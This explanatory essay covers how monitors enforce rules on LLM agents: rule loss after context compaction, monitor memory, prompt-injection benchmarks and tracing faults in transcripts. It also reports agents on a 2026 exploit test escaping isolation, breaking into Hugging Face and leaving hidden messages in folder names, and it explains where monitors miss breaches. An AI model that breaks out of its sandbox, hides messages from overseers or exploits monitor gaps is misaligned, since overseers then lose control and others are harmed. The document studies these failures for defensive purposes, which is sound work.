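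The database itself may explain the extremes. A companion paper, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), reports that the predictive controller, when told to save energy, rarely switched the heater on but typically ran it at full power when it did. GPT-4o could have copied this pattern from the record, though no experiment isolates that effect. The companion paper also warns that the temperature sensor is uncertain by ±0.5 °C, which makes it hard to call any of the controllers better than the others. The differences in heater use are a firmer result than the ranking by error.

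One successful run shows how the database is supposed to help. The greenhouse was at 27.1 °C, the target was 27.34 °C, and the prompt put low fan use first. GPT-4o looked up the start and end of an earlier run, then retrieved its temperatures and settings. The printed sample shows heater settings from 42 to 100 per cent, all with the fan off. GPT-4o used these old commands as evidence rather than simply repeating one, and chose about 30 per cent with the fan off because, it explained, the higher settings had accompanied larger rises in temperature.

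In the run where GPT-4o cited "historical data" that it had never retrieved, it chose roughly the same settings it had used recently. But the printed prompt contains no recent commands, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o copied them. It may have made a similar guess again. Rasheed and colleagues call the setting arbitrary and the cause of the failure unexplained.

The proposed check for retrieved evidence would have stopped this command. But it needs a safe setting to fall back on while the controller queries again, and it would also accept a row of data irrelevant to the present situation.

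### Agents that redo finished work

When a language-model agent repeats a command, it often repeats a completed task. Lee and Choi found that agents without past screenshots get stuck in loops, but an agent with a full record can repeat itself too. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) simulates projects such as buying goods from a supplier. The user requests steps out of order, cancels some, and sometimes mentions a finished step without asking for it again. The agent has to carry out each permitted step exactly once unless the user orders a repeat.

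The experiment kept the model and the projects the same and varied only how the agent received the record of completed steps. The table shows results for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, run without step-by-step reasoning at each turn.

| What the agent receives | Successful projects (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38 |
| The conversation and an exact checklist | 55 |
| The conversation and a direct instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84 |
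| The same instructions, plus a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98 |

In one project, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again under a new order number. The agent with the checklist noted that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then booked it a second time. The agent had read an accurate record, so better record-keeping alone would not have prevented the repeat. An agent that wrote its own status list did better than one that received the accurate checklist, even though nothing verified the agent's own list.

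The stricter forms have drawbacks. The software has to extract the steps and their order from the user's instructions, and it makes an extra model call each turn to match the request to a step. If either goes wrong, the gate enforces the wrong rule. On a test of airline customer service, the gate raised the large model's success rate from 39 to 54 per cent but made no difference for a smaller model that rarely broke the rules. On a test where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text that a task was due, the smaller model did worse with the gate than with the plain conversation. Step-by-step reasoning also narrowed the gaps for the large model, so a capable agent may gain little from a gate.

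### Rules that disappear when old history goes

In those tests, the agent drifted from its instructions even though it could see the whole conversation. Compaction can also cause drift, because it can remove the instruction itself. As *Lost in Context Compaction* describes, the software usually summarises the history when its length reaches a set fraction of the model's input limit. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and a fraction of 0.9, this happens at 180,000 tokens.

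*Governance Decay* attributes the resulting violations to the loss of the rule when the history is shortened. In a sample of shortened histories, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived and in 38 per cent of the 315 cases where it did not. In a separate test, the model GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when it was removed by hand from a summary, and never when it was restored. GLM-5.1 also committed no violations with an unsummarised text of 5,900 tokens, so the amount of text did not cause the violations at that length.

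How often agents broke rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. The three agents broke rules 7 to 13 per cent of the time with summaries by GLM-5.1, and 33 to 93 per cent of the time with summaries by DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5.1, acting on DeepSeek-V4's summaries, broke them 53 per cent of the time. A designer who tests only the acting model could approve an agent that becomes unsafe when a different model writes its summaries.

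Cutting the summary's limit from 300 words to 15 also reduced the share of rules that survived, from 88 to 23 per cent. Violations rose most for rules that a model has no independent reason to follow, increasing by 50 percentage points for organisational policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for rules such as not destroying a production database. The hall's rule about the heater and fan is like the organisational policies, because a model would not learn from its general training that the two must not run together.

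Repeated summaries make this worse. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* shows this with agents that had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

The loss barely affected task scores. The two models that could read a million tokens scored about the same whether summarising began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. An agent can reopen its files to see what it has built, but it has no other copy of the rules, so test scores would give a designer little warning that the rules had been lost. Summarising later did help an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers with the earliest trigger and about 0.60 when summarising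 began at 260,000 tokens or later.

### Keeping the rules and cutting the rest

The most direct remedy is to re-insert the rules after every summary. In *Governance Decay*, this took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero for all seven models. Rules also survived intact in the system message, which holds instructions that the software does not summarize. When the same rules were in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output, violations rose by 50, 45 and 33 points, respectively.

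Re-insertion adds little text, but it doesn't always work this well. In the inbox test of *Lost in Context Compaction*, restating the constraint reduced unapproved deletions but did not end them, and *Governance Decay* itself reports cases where simple re-insertion fails. Someone also has to decide which entries are rules. In the hall, the fan rule should return after every summary, but the operator's exception should return only until 10:00. If the software keeps re-inserting the exception after that, the controller receives an instruction to break the rule.

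Lindenbauer and colleagues dropped old outputs but kept the commands, which also leaves the instructions untouched. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a version that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent output. For every model, its scores on reproducing research papers were close to those of ordinary summarising. The method delays summarising but doesn't rule it out, so an agent that works for long enough still needs its rules re-inserted.

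Removing the agent's earlier reasoning is riskier. It lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not affect two other models, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another. Saving the complete history to a file before each summary improved no model's results, even though the agent could look up anything it had lost, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent whose summary omits a rule may also have no reason to look for it in the file.

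## Which violations can a monitor detect from a limited history?

The gate that stopped agents from repeating finished work relied on a record of the steps they had completed, and enforcing some of the hall's rules requires a similar record. Suppose the controller switches the fan off at 10:30 while the heater is at 40 per cent. The rules normally allow both settings, but a fume alarm sounded at 10:20 and nobody has checked the room since, so the fan should have stayed on. A monitor that judges each command by itself cannot detect this breach, because the breach depends on the order of events.

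*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compares such a memoryless check with the paper's monitor, ContrAgent, on four kinds of rule for agents that call software tools.

| Kind of rule | Example | A sequence that breaks it | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Refund only after a policy check | Refund, then check | Whether the check has happened |
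| History | Nobody changes a file after its money-laundering check | Check, then change | Whether the check has happened |
| Count | At most two transfers | Three transfers | The number of transfers so far |
| Reconfirmation | After reading untrusted content, confirm again before sending | Read a web page, then send | Whether a confirmation has followed the reading |

The test used one short constructed sequence of calls for each of four rules. Each sequence breaks its rule using only calls that also occur in a permitted sequence. The memoryless check gives a call the same verdict wherever it occurs, so it missed all four breaches. ContrAgent caught all four and let the permitted sequences through. These constructed sequences show that such breaches are possible, but not how common they are.

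The formula Xiao and colleagues give for the reconfirmation rule doesn't quite match its description. It forbids sending messages until the first reconfirmation and requires nothing afterwards. It would therefore allow an agent to obtain one confirmation, read a malicious email and then send a message. To close this gap, the rule has to require a reconfirmation since the agent last read untrusted content, rather than at any point since the session began.

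### Five entries or one bit

The hall's managers face the same problem with their fume alarm. They add a rule that, once the alarm has sounded, the controller may switch the fan off only if an operator has approved this since the last alarm. Until then the fan stays on, and the heater has to stay at or below 50 per cent because the older rule forbids running the fan with the heater any higher.

| Time | Morning A | Morning B |
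|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 10:21 to 10:23 | Heater 40 per cent, fan on | Heater 40 per cent, fan on |
| 10:24 | Operator approves switching the fan off | Heater 40 per cent, fan on |
| 10:25 to 10:29 | Heater 40 per cent, fan on | Heater 40 per cent, fan on |
| 10:30 | Controller requests fan off | Controller requests fan off |
| Permitted? | Yes | No |

A monitor that reads only the last five entries gets the same input on both mornings, so it must give the same answer. It either allows the breach on morning B or blocks a legitimate command on morning A. A longer window fails in the same way if the controller waits longer. For example, a window of 60 entries fails if the controller waits until 11:30.

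The monitor can solve this problem by storing one bit, which is 1 while an alarm is waiting for an approval and 0 otherwise. An alarm sets the bit to 1, an approval sets it to 0, and no other event changes it. The monitor allows the fan to go off only when the bit is 0. At 10:30 the bit is 0 on morning A and 1 on morning B, and it would still have those values a week later if no alarm or approval came in between.

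A short window would also work if it held only alarms and approvals, since the monitor needs only the latest of these. The five-entry window fails because routine commands push that entry out.

A rule that limits how many times a command may be issued needs a counter. Suppose the heater has a safety cut-out, and the controller may reset it at most twice between an engineer's visits. The resets may be days apart, so a record of the last five minutes would usually contain none of them. The monitor instead counts the resets it allows and returns the count to 0 when the engineer signs off. The count can only be 0, 1 or 2, so it fits in two bits.

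If the monitor counts a reset only after the heater confirms it, and the confirmation gets lost, the controller could send a third reset. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by recording an allowed call before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

The rule about 30 minutes of hard heating in any hour takes more memory, because the monitor has to track both the total and when each of those minutes drops out of the past hour. The simplest solution is to store 60 bits, one for each minute.

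### How much memory a rule needs

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider examined execution monitors, which watch a program step by step and halt it before a step that would break the policy. They can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose breach happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired later. The fan rule is a safety property, but "somebody must inspect the hall after every alarm" isn't, because the inspection could still happen at any later time.

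ContrAgent leaves such an obligation open until the session ends and then counts it as failed. The managers could instead set a deadline, such as 30 minutes, after which the breach is definite. The monitor can refuse a fan command, but it cannot make anyone inspect the hall, so it can only raise an alert about a missed inspection. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, similarly separates events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and his compiler rejects a policy that tries to block an event of the second kind.

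Schneider's monitors could have unlimited memory. In *Access Control by Tracking Shallow Execution History* (2004), Philip Fong asked what a monitor can still enforce if it records only which events it has allowed, without their order or number. Such a monitor can enforce several practical policies, such as one that bars a consultant who has opened one bank's files from opening a competitor's. It would also be able to enforce the refund rule and the money-laundering rule. But it can't enforce "at most two transfers", because the set of past events is the same after one transfer as after two. It also can't enforce the fan rule, because the set is the same whether the approval came before or after the alarm.

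In *Execution Monitoring Enforcement under Memory-Limitation Constraints* (2008), Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi model monitors as bounded history automata, which keep a history of limited size and update it as events arrive. They classify policies by whether such a monitor can enforce them.

We can calculate exactly how much memory a monitor needs to check a rule. Two histories are interchangeable if the same continuations are legal after both. A monitor can treat interchangeable histories as the same, but it must tell all others apart. Shankar, Rollet and colleagues apply this in *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* to rules that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from state to state as it reads events. Two histories are interchangeable exactly when they bring the smallest automaton for the rule to the same state.

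The memory a rule needs therefore depends on how many groups of interchangeable histories it has. Because the monitor blocks every breach, the hall's possible histories fall into two groups under the fan rule, those with an alarm awaiting approval and those without. One bit is enough to distinguish them. The reset rule has three groups and needs two bits. In general, n groups need log₂(n) bits, rounded up.

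Some rules divide histories into infinitely many groups that a monitor must tell apart. Suppose each approval allowed the controller to switch the fan off once, and operators could approve any number of times in advance. A history with three unused approvals would allow three more switch-offs, and one with four would allow four. The monitor would need to distinguish every possible number of unused approvals, so no fixed amount of memory would be enough. Capping unused approvals at seven would leave eight groups (zero to seven), which fit in three bits.

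A 64-bit counter would never run out in practice, so the theoretical limit rarely matters for a single count. Rules that apply separately to many things use more memory. If a building has 200 fans, each with its own alarm and approvals, the monitor needs 200 bits. If an agent may pay only people it has dealt with before, the monitor needs a list that grows with each new name.

Monitors that delay commands need a second kind of memory, a buffer for the commands they hold back. Shankar and colleagues study an enforcer that holds events until a later one completes a permitted sequence, then releases them together. If the buffer fills up, dropping the oldest or newest event could release a sequence that breaks the rule. Their enforcer instead drops as few events as possible, chooses ones whose removal does not affect the rule, and permanently switches to a "degraded" mode to warn the user. They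 assume that delaying one event does not influence later ones. This may be true of messages on a network, but it is not true of a heater, where each command depends on the temperature that the last one produced.

### Previous, once and since

Designers can write most of these rules with three past-time operators. Sankar and colleagues use all three in LeanGuard, which checks an agent's calls against formal policies. Software can update each operator's value using only its previous value and the newest event.

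| Operator | When it is true | How the monitor updates its bit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous p | p was true at the preceding event | Store the present value of p for next time |
| Once p | p has been true at some point | 1 if the old bit was 1 or p is true now |
| p since q | q was true at some point, and p has been true at every event after it | 1 if q is true now, or if the old bit was 1 and p is true now |

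The fan rule uses the operator "since", and the monitor blocks a switch-off when "no approval since alarm" is true. One bit records whether this condition is true. On morning A, the alarm at 10:20 sets the bit to 1, the ordinary commands leave it at 1, and the approval at 10:24 sets it to 0. On morning B, the bit never returns to 0. The monitor reads each event once and can then delete it. A rule with three operators needs three bits, so dozens of rules would fit in a few dozen bytes, apart from any counters and times.

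A restart is more dangerous for a monitor with so little memory. If the monitor crashes at 10:22 and restarts with the bit at 0, it loses the record of the alarm and allows the fan to be switched off. LeanGuard denies a call when the evidence a rule needs is missing or malformed. The hall's monitor should likewise restart with the bit at 1, which at worst adds one unnecessary approval for the operator.

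A monitor has to store times to check rules with time limits. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives three rules for a building. A zone's temperature setting may exceed 28 only during maintenance, a compressor may start only if its damper has opened in the past three hours, and a door may unlock only after a badge check in the past three hours. The monitor needs one bit per building for the maintenance rule, and the time of the latest opening or badge check for each of the others. A further rule allows no more than two actuations of a device within six hours, so the monitor has to keep the times of the last two.

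Kekatos and colleagues ran the three building rules on a log of 20 events with MonPoly, an existing program for checking such rules. It flagged all six breaches and none of the seven permitted actions. In one breach, the compressor started four hours after the damper opened, which broke the rule only because of the elapsed time. They wrote the log themselves, so the result shows what the rules can express but not how often breaches occur in real buildings.

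Galletta's system, BPFence, turns similar rules into small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. His main example is an attacker who reads a private login key, connects to another machine on the remote-login port, and then runs a command. Many programs legitimately do any one of these things. The monitor records whether each process has read a key and whether it has since made such a connection. Once a process has done both, the kernel blocks its next attempt to run a command and kills the process.

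Galletta proves that the monitors his compiler produces match the written policies. But he assumes that attackers do not try to evade the policies, for instance by splitting the steps between processes. Each process has its own memory, so if one reads the key and another connects, neither completes the sequence. The hall would have a similar gap if one controller received the alarm and another ran the fan, each with its own bit.

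### Results on tool-using agents

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on live agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each task came with a written procedure, which in some tasks forbade what the customer wanted. The table gives averages over the seven settings, with 40 tasks in each.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed (per cent) | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked (per cent) | Median extra time per task (seconds) |
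|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 32 | 0 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 | 0.905 |
| Second language model judges every call | 24 | 98 | 1.34 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 | 0.135 |

Without any safeguard, the median task took 1.96 seconds. The second model was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked so much that the agent completed few permitted tasks. Putting the procedure in the prompt worked for short procedures, but as the number of rules grew from one or two to ten or more, the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 87 to 18 per cent. ContrAgent's share stayed at 77 per cent or above.

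With a weaker model, the prompt's average safety fell from 94 to 45 per cent. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98 per cent, because its verdict does not depend on the model that proposes the call, but the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90 to 68 per cent.

Recording where a value came from also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Xiao and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of 22 models in AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. Their monitor blocked a call if its target had appeared in a tool's output, was absent from the user's message and was not a legitimate target for the task. It cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent and wrongly blocked 0.8 per cent of harmless runs. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds, against about 50 for a trained classifier and 500 for a language-model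 filter. However, the monitor's list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. Of the attacks that got through, 82 per cent made no harmful tool call, so a monitor of tool calls could not have stopped them.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that keeps the full list of calls and results instead of a few bits. Agent-C uses a logic solver to check whether each proposed call would break a rule and, if so, makes the model generate another. In one example, an agent with a different safeguard disclosed a customer's order without checking who was asking. The Agent-C rule requires an earlier successful identity check and a match between the identity found and the owner of the order. A single bit recording that a check had succeeded would let a customer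 who had proved her own identity see someone else's order.

In simulated retail and airline customer service, Agent-C raised agents' compliance with the policy from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Agent-C can also query the company's database, for example to find how a customer originally paid, and a monitor does not need to remember anything it can reliably look up when a command arrives.

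Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on similar customer-service tasks with five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with it they executed none. Overall task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when LeanGuard told the agent only that it had refused a call. When the refusal also named the broken rule and gave a hint, the rate was 70.9 per cent, which was not a statistically significant drop from the unguarded rate.

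LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in these tests. About a quarter of them (411) lacked a required earlier event or ordering, usually because the agent had acted before identifying the customer or reading the record. Sequence errors were common, but 164 of the 411 came from two rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The sessions had permission to read data but not to change it, and this restriction, rather than the history, probably provided much of the protection.

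### Benchmarks with too little history

Kekatos and colleagues found a problem with testing these rules on recorded runs. They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending data out, and replayed existing recordings without running any agent. On AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, the rules fired in 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless runs. On STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from individually harmless calls, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 71.8 per cent. Three other monitoring programs, one a formally verified version of MonPoly, gave the same result on STAC.

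We can learn little about the value of history from these rates, because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The condition "unless somebody approved it earlier" never applied, so the rules fired on every risky type of action, as a list of forbidden keywords would have done. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4 per cent of the successful attacks but also fired in 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because attacks and harmless tasks alike involve sending money.

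Approvals appear in 6 of the 483 STAC attacks and in 2 of the 571 records of a third benchmark, R-Judge. None of the three benchmarks includes real times, so they can't test a rule such as "approval within the last 24 hours". Adding an approval field to AgentDojo would not help, because each run has only one user message, at the start, and the agent never brings the user a proposal to approve.

In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose conversations average about seven user messages, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs. But the benchmark has no attacks, and recordings that include both permissions and attacks would be a much better test of history-based rules. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, including its time, the approval it relies on, the state before and after, and whether its source is trusted.

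Where the recordings hold a usable history, using it reduces false alarms. In a narrower rule for banking, a payment triggers an alarm only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's earlier data. Compared with the general rule for payments, this rule detected 70.0 instead of 79.2 per cent of successful attacks, but it raised an alarm in 24.0 instead of 44.0 per cent of harmless runs, of which there were only 25. Across all the models in the recordings, it removed a false alarm in 75 of 700 harmless runs and added none. The rule works only if nobody can plant a recipient in the earlier data.

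An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. With the general rules on AgentDojo, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of successful attacks, usually about one call earlier. In another 17.7 per cent, the alarm came only at the final harmful call, which is still early enough if the monitor can block that call. Such short warnings would be of little use if the monitor can only alert an operator.

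### Slow drift

Some failures consist of many small steps with no forbidden sequence among them. Suppose the hall's controller may change the target temperature by up to 0.2 °C a day, and raises it by that amount every day for a month. The target goes from 20 to 26 °C, although every change is within the limit. A monitor that compares each target only with the previous one finds no breach. If the monitor stores the last target an operator approved and allows no more than 1 °C above it, it catches the drift on the sixth day. The monitor needs to store only that one number, provided the controller cannot change it.

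Drift from an agent's task is harder to measure. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, studied agents that use ordinary tools in plausible ways but gradually leave the user's task, for example by reading files unrelated to the request. They tried nine measures of single steps with three language models as evaluators, and the best combination had an AUC of 73.49 per cent. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

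They then had language models score whole runs on whether the agent stayed within its role, pursued the user's goal, and based its actions on evidence. These scores reached an AUC between 97 and 99 per cent. The evaluators received both more history and better questions, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the history.

RGE, a live monitor by He and colleagues, starts by having a language model list what the task requires and what would prove each part complete. At every step, the model fills in a fixed form about the latest action. Ordinary code then updates the list of finished and unfinished parts, scores the deviation on the three questions, and adds up the deviations over time. The monitor's state is a checklist with its evidence and a few running scores, and anyone with the completed forms can recompute it.

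RGE had an F1 score above 93 per cent on each of three sets of tasks with the two larger models that He and colleagues tried as evaluators. F1 combines the share of drifting runs that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. He and colleagues built the drifting runs around the same three questions that RGE uses, so other kinds of drift may be harder to find. RGE also did worse on agents that go through the motions of a task without completing it, especially when nothing outside the agent shows whether the work is done.

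### Rules that nobody has written yet

A monitor's state contains only the information needed to check its rules. If the hall's monitor keeps one bit for the fan rule and deletes everything else, the managers cannot later find out how long the fan ran after each alarm. The monitor also lacks the history needed to apply a new rule to earlier commands. Suppose the managers decide in March that the controller may reset the cut-out at most ten times in a heating season. If the monitor has kept only the number of resets since the engineer's last visit, the managers cannot use it to find out how many there have been since October.

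A raw log solves this problem if it still exists. ContrAgent's checkers can run on recorded events as well as live ones, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of events. The managers could replay the season's log and pass the resulting count to the live monitor. If they have deleted the log, they have to choose a starting count, and a cautious choice may block legitimate resets until the next season.

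History-based monitors miss many violations because no rule covers them. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe customer-service runs from 23 models, and their rules caught 75.1 per cent. The most influential fact the rules relied on was whether the customer's requested action had succeeded, but correcting every error in it raised the share caught only to 75.4 per cent. They attribute the remaining quarter to breaches that no rule covered. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live trial, the rules caught only 54.7 per cent of 95 unsafe recorded runs. Kekatos and colleagues' five rules missed 136 STAC attacks because the final action, such as an edit to a spam filter, belonged to none of the five types the rules covered.

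Detection on the R-Judge benchmark, which has 301 unsafe and 270 safe records, varied widely with the choice of rules. Kekatos and colleagues' general rules flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. The rules that Xiao and colleagues derived from the benchmark's own list of risk types flagged 87.0 per cent of the unsafe records, and 97.0 per cent of their alarms were correct. A company would rarely have such a well-matched list of risks in advance.

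Learning rules from past attacks has the same difficulty. On AgentDojo, Xiao and colleagues extracted rules from the recorded attacks and used them to reduce successful attacks further, from 5.3 to 1.7 per cent. They measured this on the same attacks, so the result does not show how the rules would perform against new ones.

Writing the rules also takes skill. For three areas of customer service, Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules in 583 lines of formal code to cover 43 tools. Software drafted the rules from the written policy, and people reviewed and corrected them. Some requirements still stayed outside the formal policy. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy found breaches in 9.7 per cent of them without LeanGuard and 5.6 per cent with it. The judge makes mistakes, so the 5.6 per cent figure is only a rough estimate of what the rules missed.

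## What does the record add after something has gone wrong?

When something goes wrong that no rule covers, people have to work out later what happened, and the log is often their main evidence.

Suppose a group arrives at the village hall at 11:00 one February morning and finds it at 27 °C instead of the target 20 °C. The controller has issued 180 commands since 08:00, and an investigator picks out these entries.

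| Time | Indoor reading | Command | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 14.0 °C | Heater 75 per cent, fan off | |
| 08:47 | 18.0 °C | Heater 75 per cent, fan off | |
| 08:48 | 12.0 °C | Heater 80 per cent, fan off | |
| 08:49 to 10:59 | 12.0 °C every minute | Heater 80 per cent, fan off | |
| 09:18 | 12.0 °C | Heater 80 per cent, fan off | Software alerts the operator that the reading has not changed for 30 minutes |
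| 09:25 | 12.0 °C | Heater 80 per cent, fan off | Operator dismisses the alert |

The investigator first puts the events in order, then looks for the earliest step that would have prevented the failure if it had gone right. She can test each step by imagining it corrected. If the thermometer had still read 18 °C at 08:48, the controller would have turned the heater down as the room approached 20 °C. So the false reading is the first wrong step, and it caused the long run of 80 per cent commands.

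The false reading doesn't excuse all of the controller's later commands. At 08:48, adding heat was a reasonable response to 12 °C, since somebody might have opened the doors. But if the controller reads its last ten entries, then by 08:58 it had ten identical readings while the heater was running hard, which wouldn't happen in a real room. From then on, it was making a bad decision given the evidence it had.

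The investigator also has to check who authorised what. The log records that an operator dismissed the alert, but the investigator can't judge that decision without knowing what the operator saw in the alert and whether the managers allowed anyone to dismiss it without visiting the hall.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's transcript

The same work is harder for a language-model agent. Its transcript, the record of one run, contains messages, tool calls, results and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote before acting. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can find the fault in such a record. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the benchmark contains 184 failed runs from two systems in which several agents work together. Each run has a label for the decisive error, the earliest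 critical error that caused the failure.

The researchers compared having the model read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or use a binary search, repeatedly judging which half of the remaining log contains the fault. The table gives the share of runs in which the model named the right agent, as a range over the paper's four test conditions.

| Method | Right agent named (per cent) |
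|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1 to 55.2 |
| Binary search | 30.1 to 51.7 |
| Step by step | 26.0 to 35.2 |
| Random guess | 12.0 to 29.1 |

Even the best method was wrong almost half the time. In one condition, step-by-step reading scored 26.0 per cent, below the 29.1 per cent for random guessing. But reading in smaller pieces was better at finding the exact step, which the researchers attribute to models' difficulty in retrieving details from a long text. An investigator with a long log might therefore use all of it to identify the responsible agent, then read that agent's part closely.

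Naming the step is harder than naming the agent because there are more candidates. In a run of 120 steps, a random guess is right less than 1 per cent of the time. Some benchmarks allow for this by accepting near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, which gives the investigating model a fuller record of each run than earlier tests did. The paper reports one score for the exact step and another that accepts any answer within a fixed distance of it. If that distance were two steps, up to five answers would count as correct.

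People find the step where a run went wrong more reliably than models do, but they disagree more on longer runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports how well annotators agreed on the critical error in 486 failed runs, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for 400 customer-service runs averaging 29.3 steps, and 0.67 for 86 programming runs averaging 119.7 steps. So a model that disagrees with the label on a long run is not always wrong, because another person might have disagreed too.

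*TRAJDEBUG* also shows why the earliest mistake is not always the critical one. Its method lists candidate mistakes with quoted evidence, and a language model then picks the one whose first step best explains the failure. Suppose an agent wastes half its budget early on and later misreads an instruction. The waste counts as the critical error only if it plausibly kept the agent from avoiding the later mistake. In both sets of runs, the critical error was most often a reasoning error (60.7 and 57.1 per cent). The researchers take this to mean that agents mainly fail by misinterpreting what they have already read.

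The published scores are difficult to compare. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that one debugging tool reports results on all 184 Who&When runs and counts an answer only if both agent and step are right, while *CatchBench* itself scores the step alone on 126 of them. It adds that a run may contain poor steps other than the one the annotators marked. Two newer approaches try to account for such cases. *RecordRoute* (2026) requires a method to name the responsible agent, the earliest decisive step and the type of error, but allows several agents or steps to count as correct for the same failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has models give a reason for each faulty step and say what the agent should have done, and GPT-5.1 grades these answers against human annotations. The ranking of the models barely changed when two other models did the grading.

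Labeling also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to read each run closely. One way to avoid this is to plant a known error in a working run, as in the 12,326 runs that *CatchBench* describes. The faulty step is then certain, but a planted error may not resemble one that an agent makes by itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) instead uses ordinary failed runs with no steps marked. Software can often collect these automatically, since it only has to check whether the task succeeded. The method, SOAP, builds a reference from these runs, gives each step of a new run an error score, and picks the step with the highest score as the error.

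Each of these benchmarks starts with a single run already known to have failed. In the 2026 incidents, investigators had thousands of runs and first had to discover that something had happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and left messages for each other in its folder names.

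Hugging Face discovered the break-in from its own records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), language models sort its security data, and several related signals pointed to an intruder. Analysis agents then rebuilt the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the log contained only the attacker's actions, so Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the attack.

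*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the logs of an outside code sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform logs.

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have connected the activity at OpenAI to the break-in from its own records alone. According to OpenAI's technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and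 its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Willison (2026) picks out this exchange as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

With both sets of records, OpenAI could put the events of the break-in in order, to the minute. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face server opened a malicious dataset and returned its internal settings, including credentials. Those credentials were on the agents' message board at 05:04. The first command ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. An alert during the almost eleven and a half hours between the first leak and that command could still have prevented the worst of the damage.

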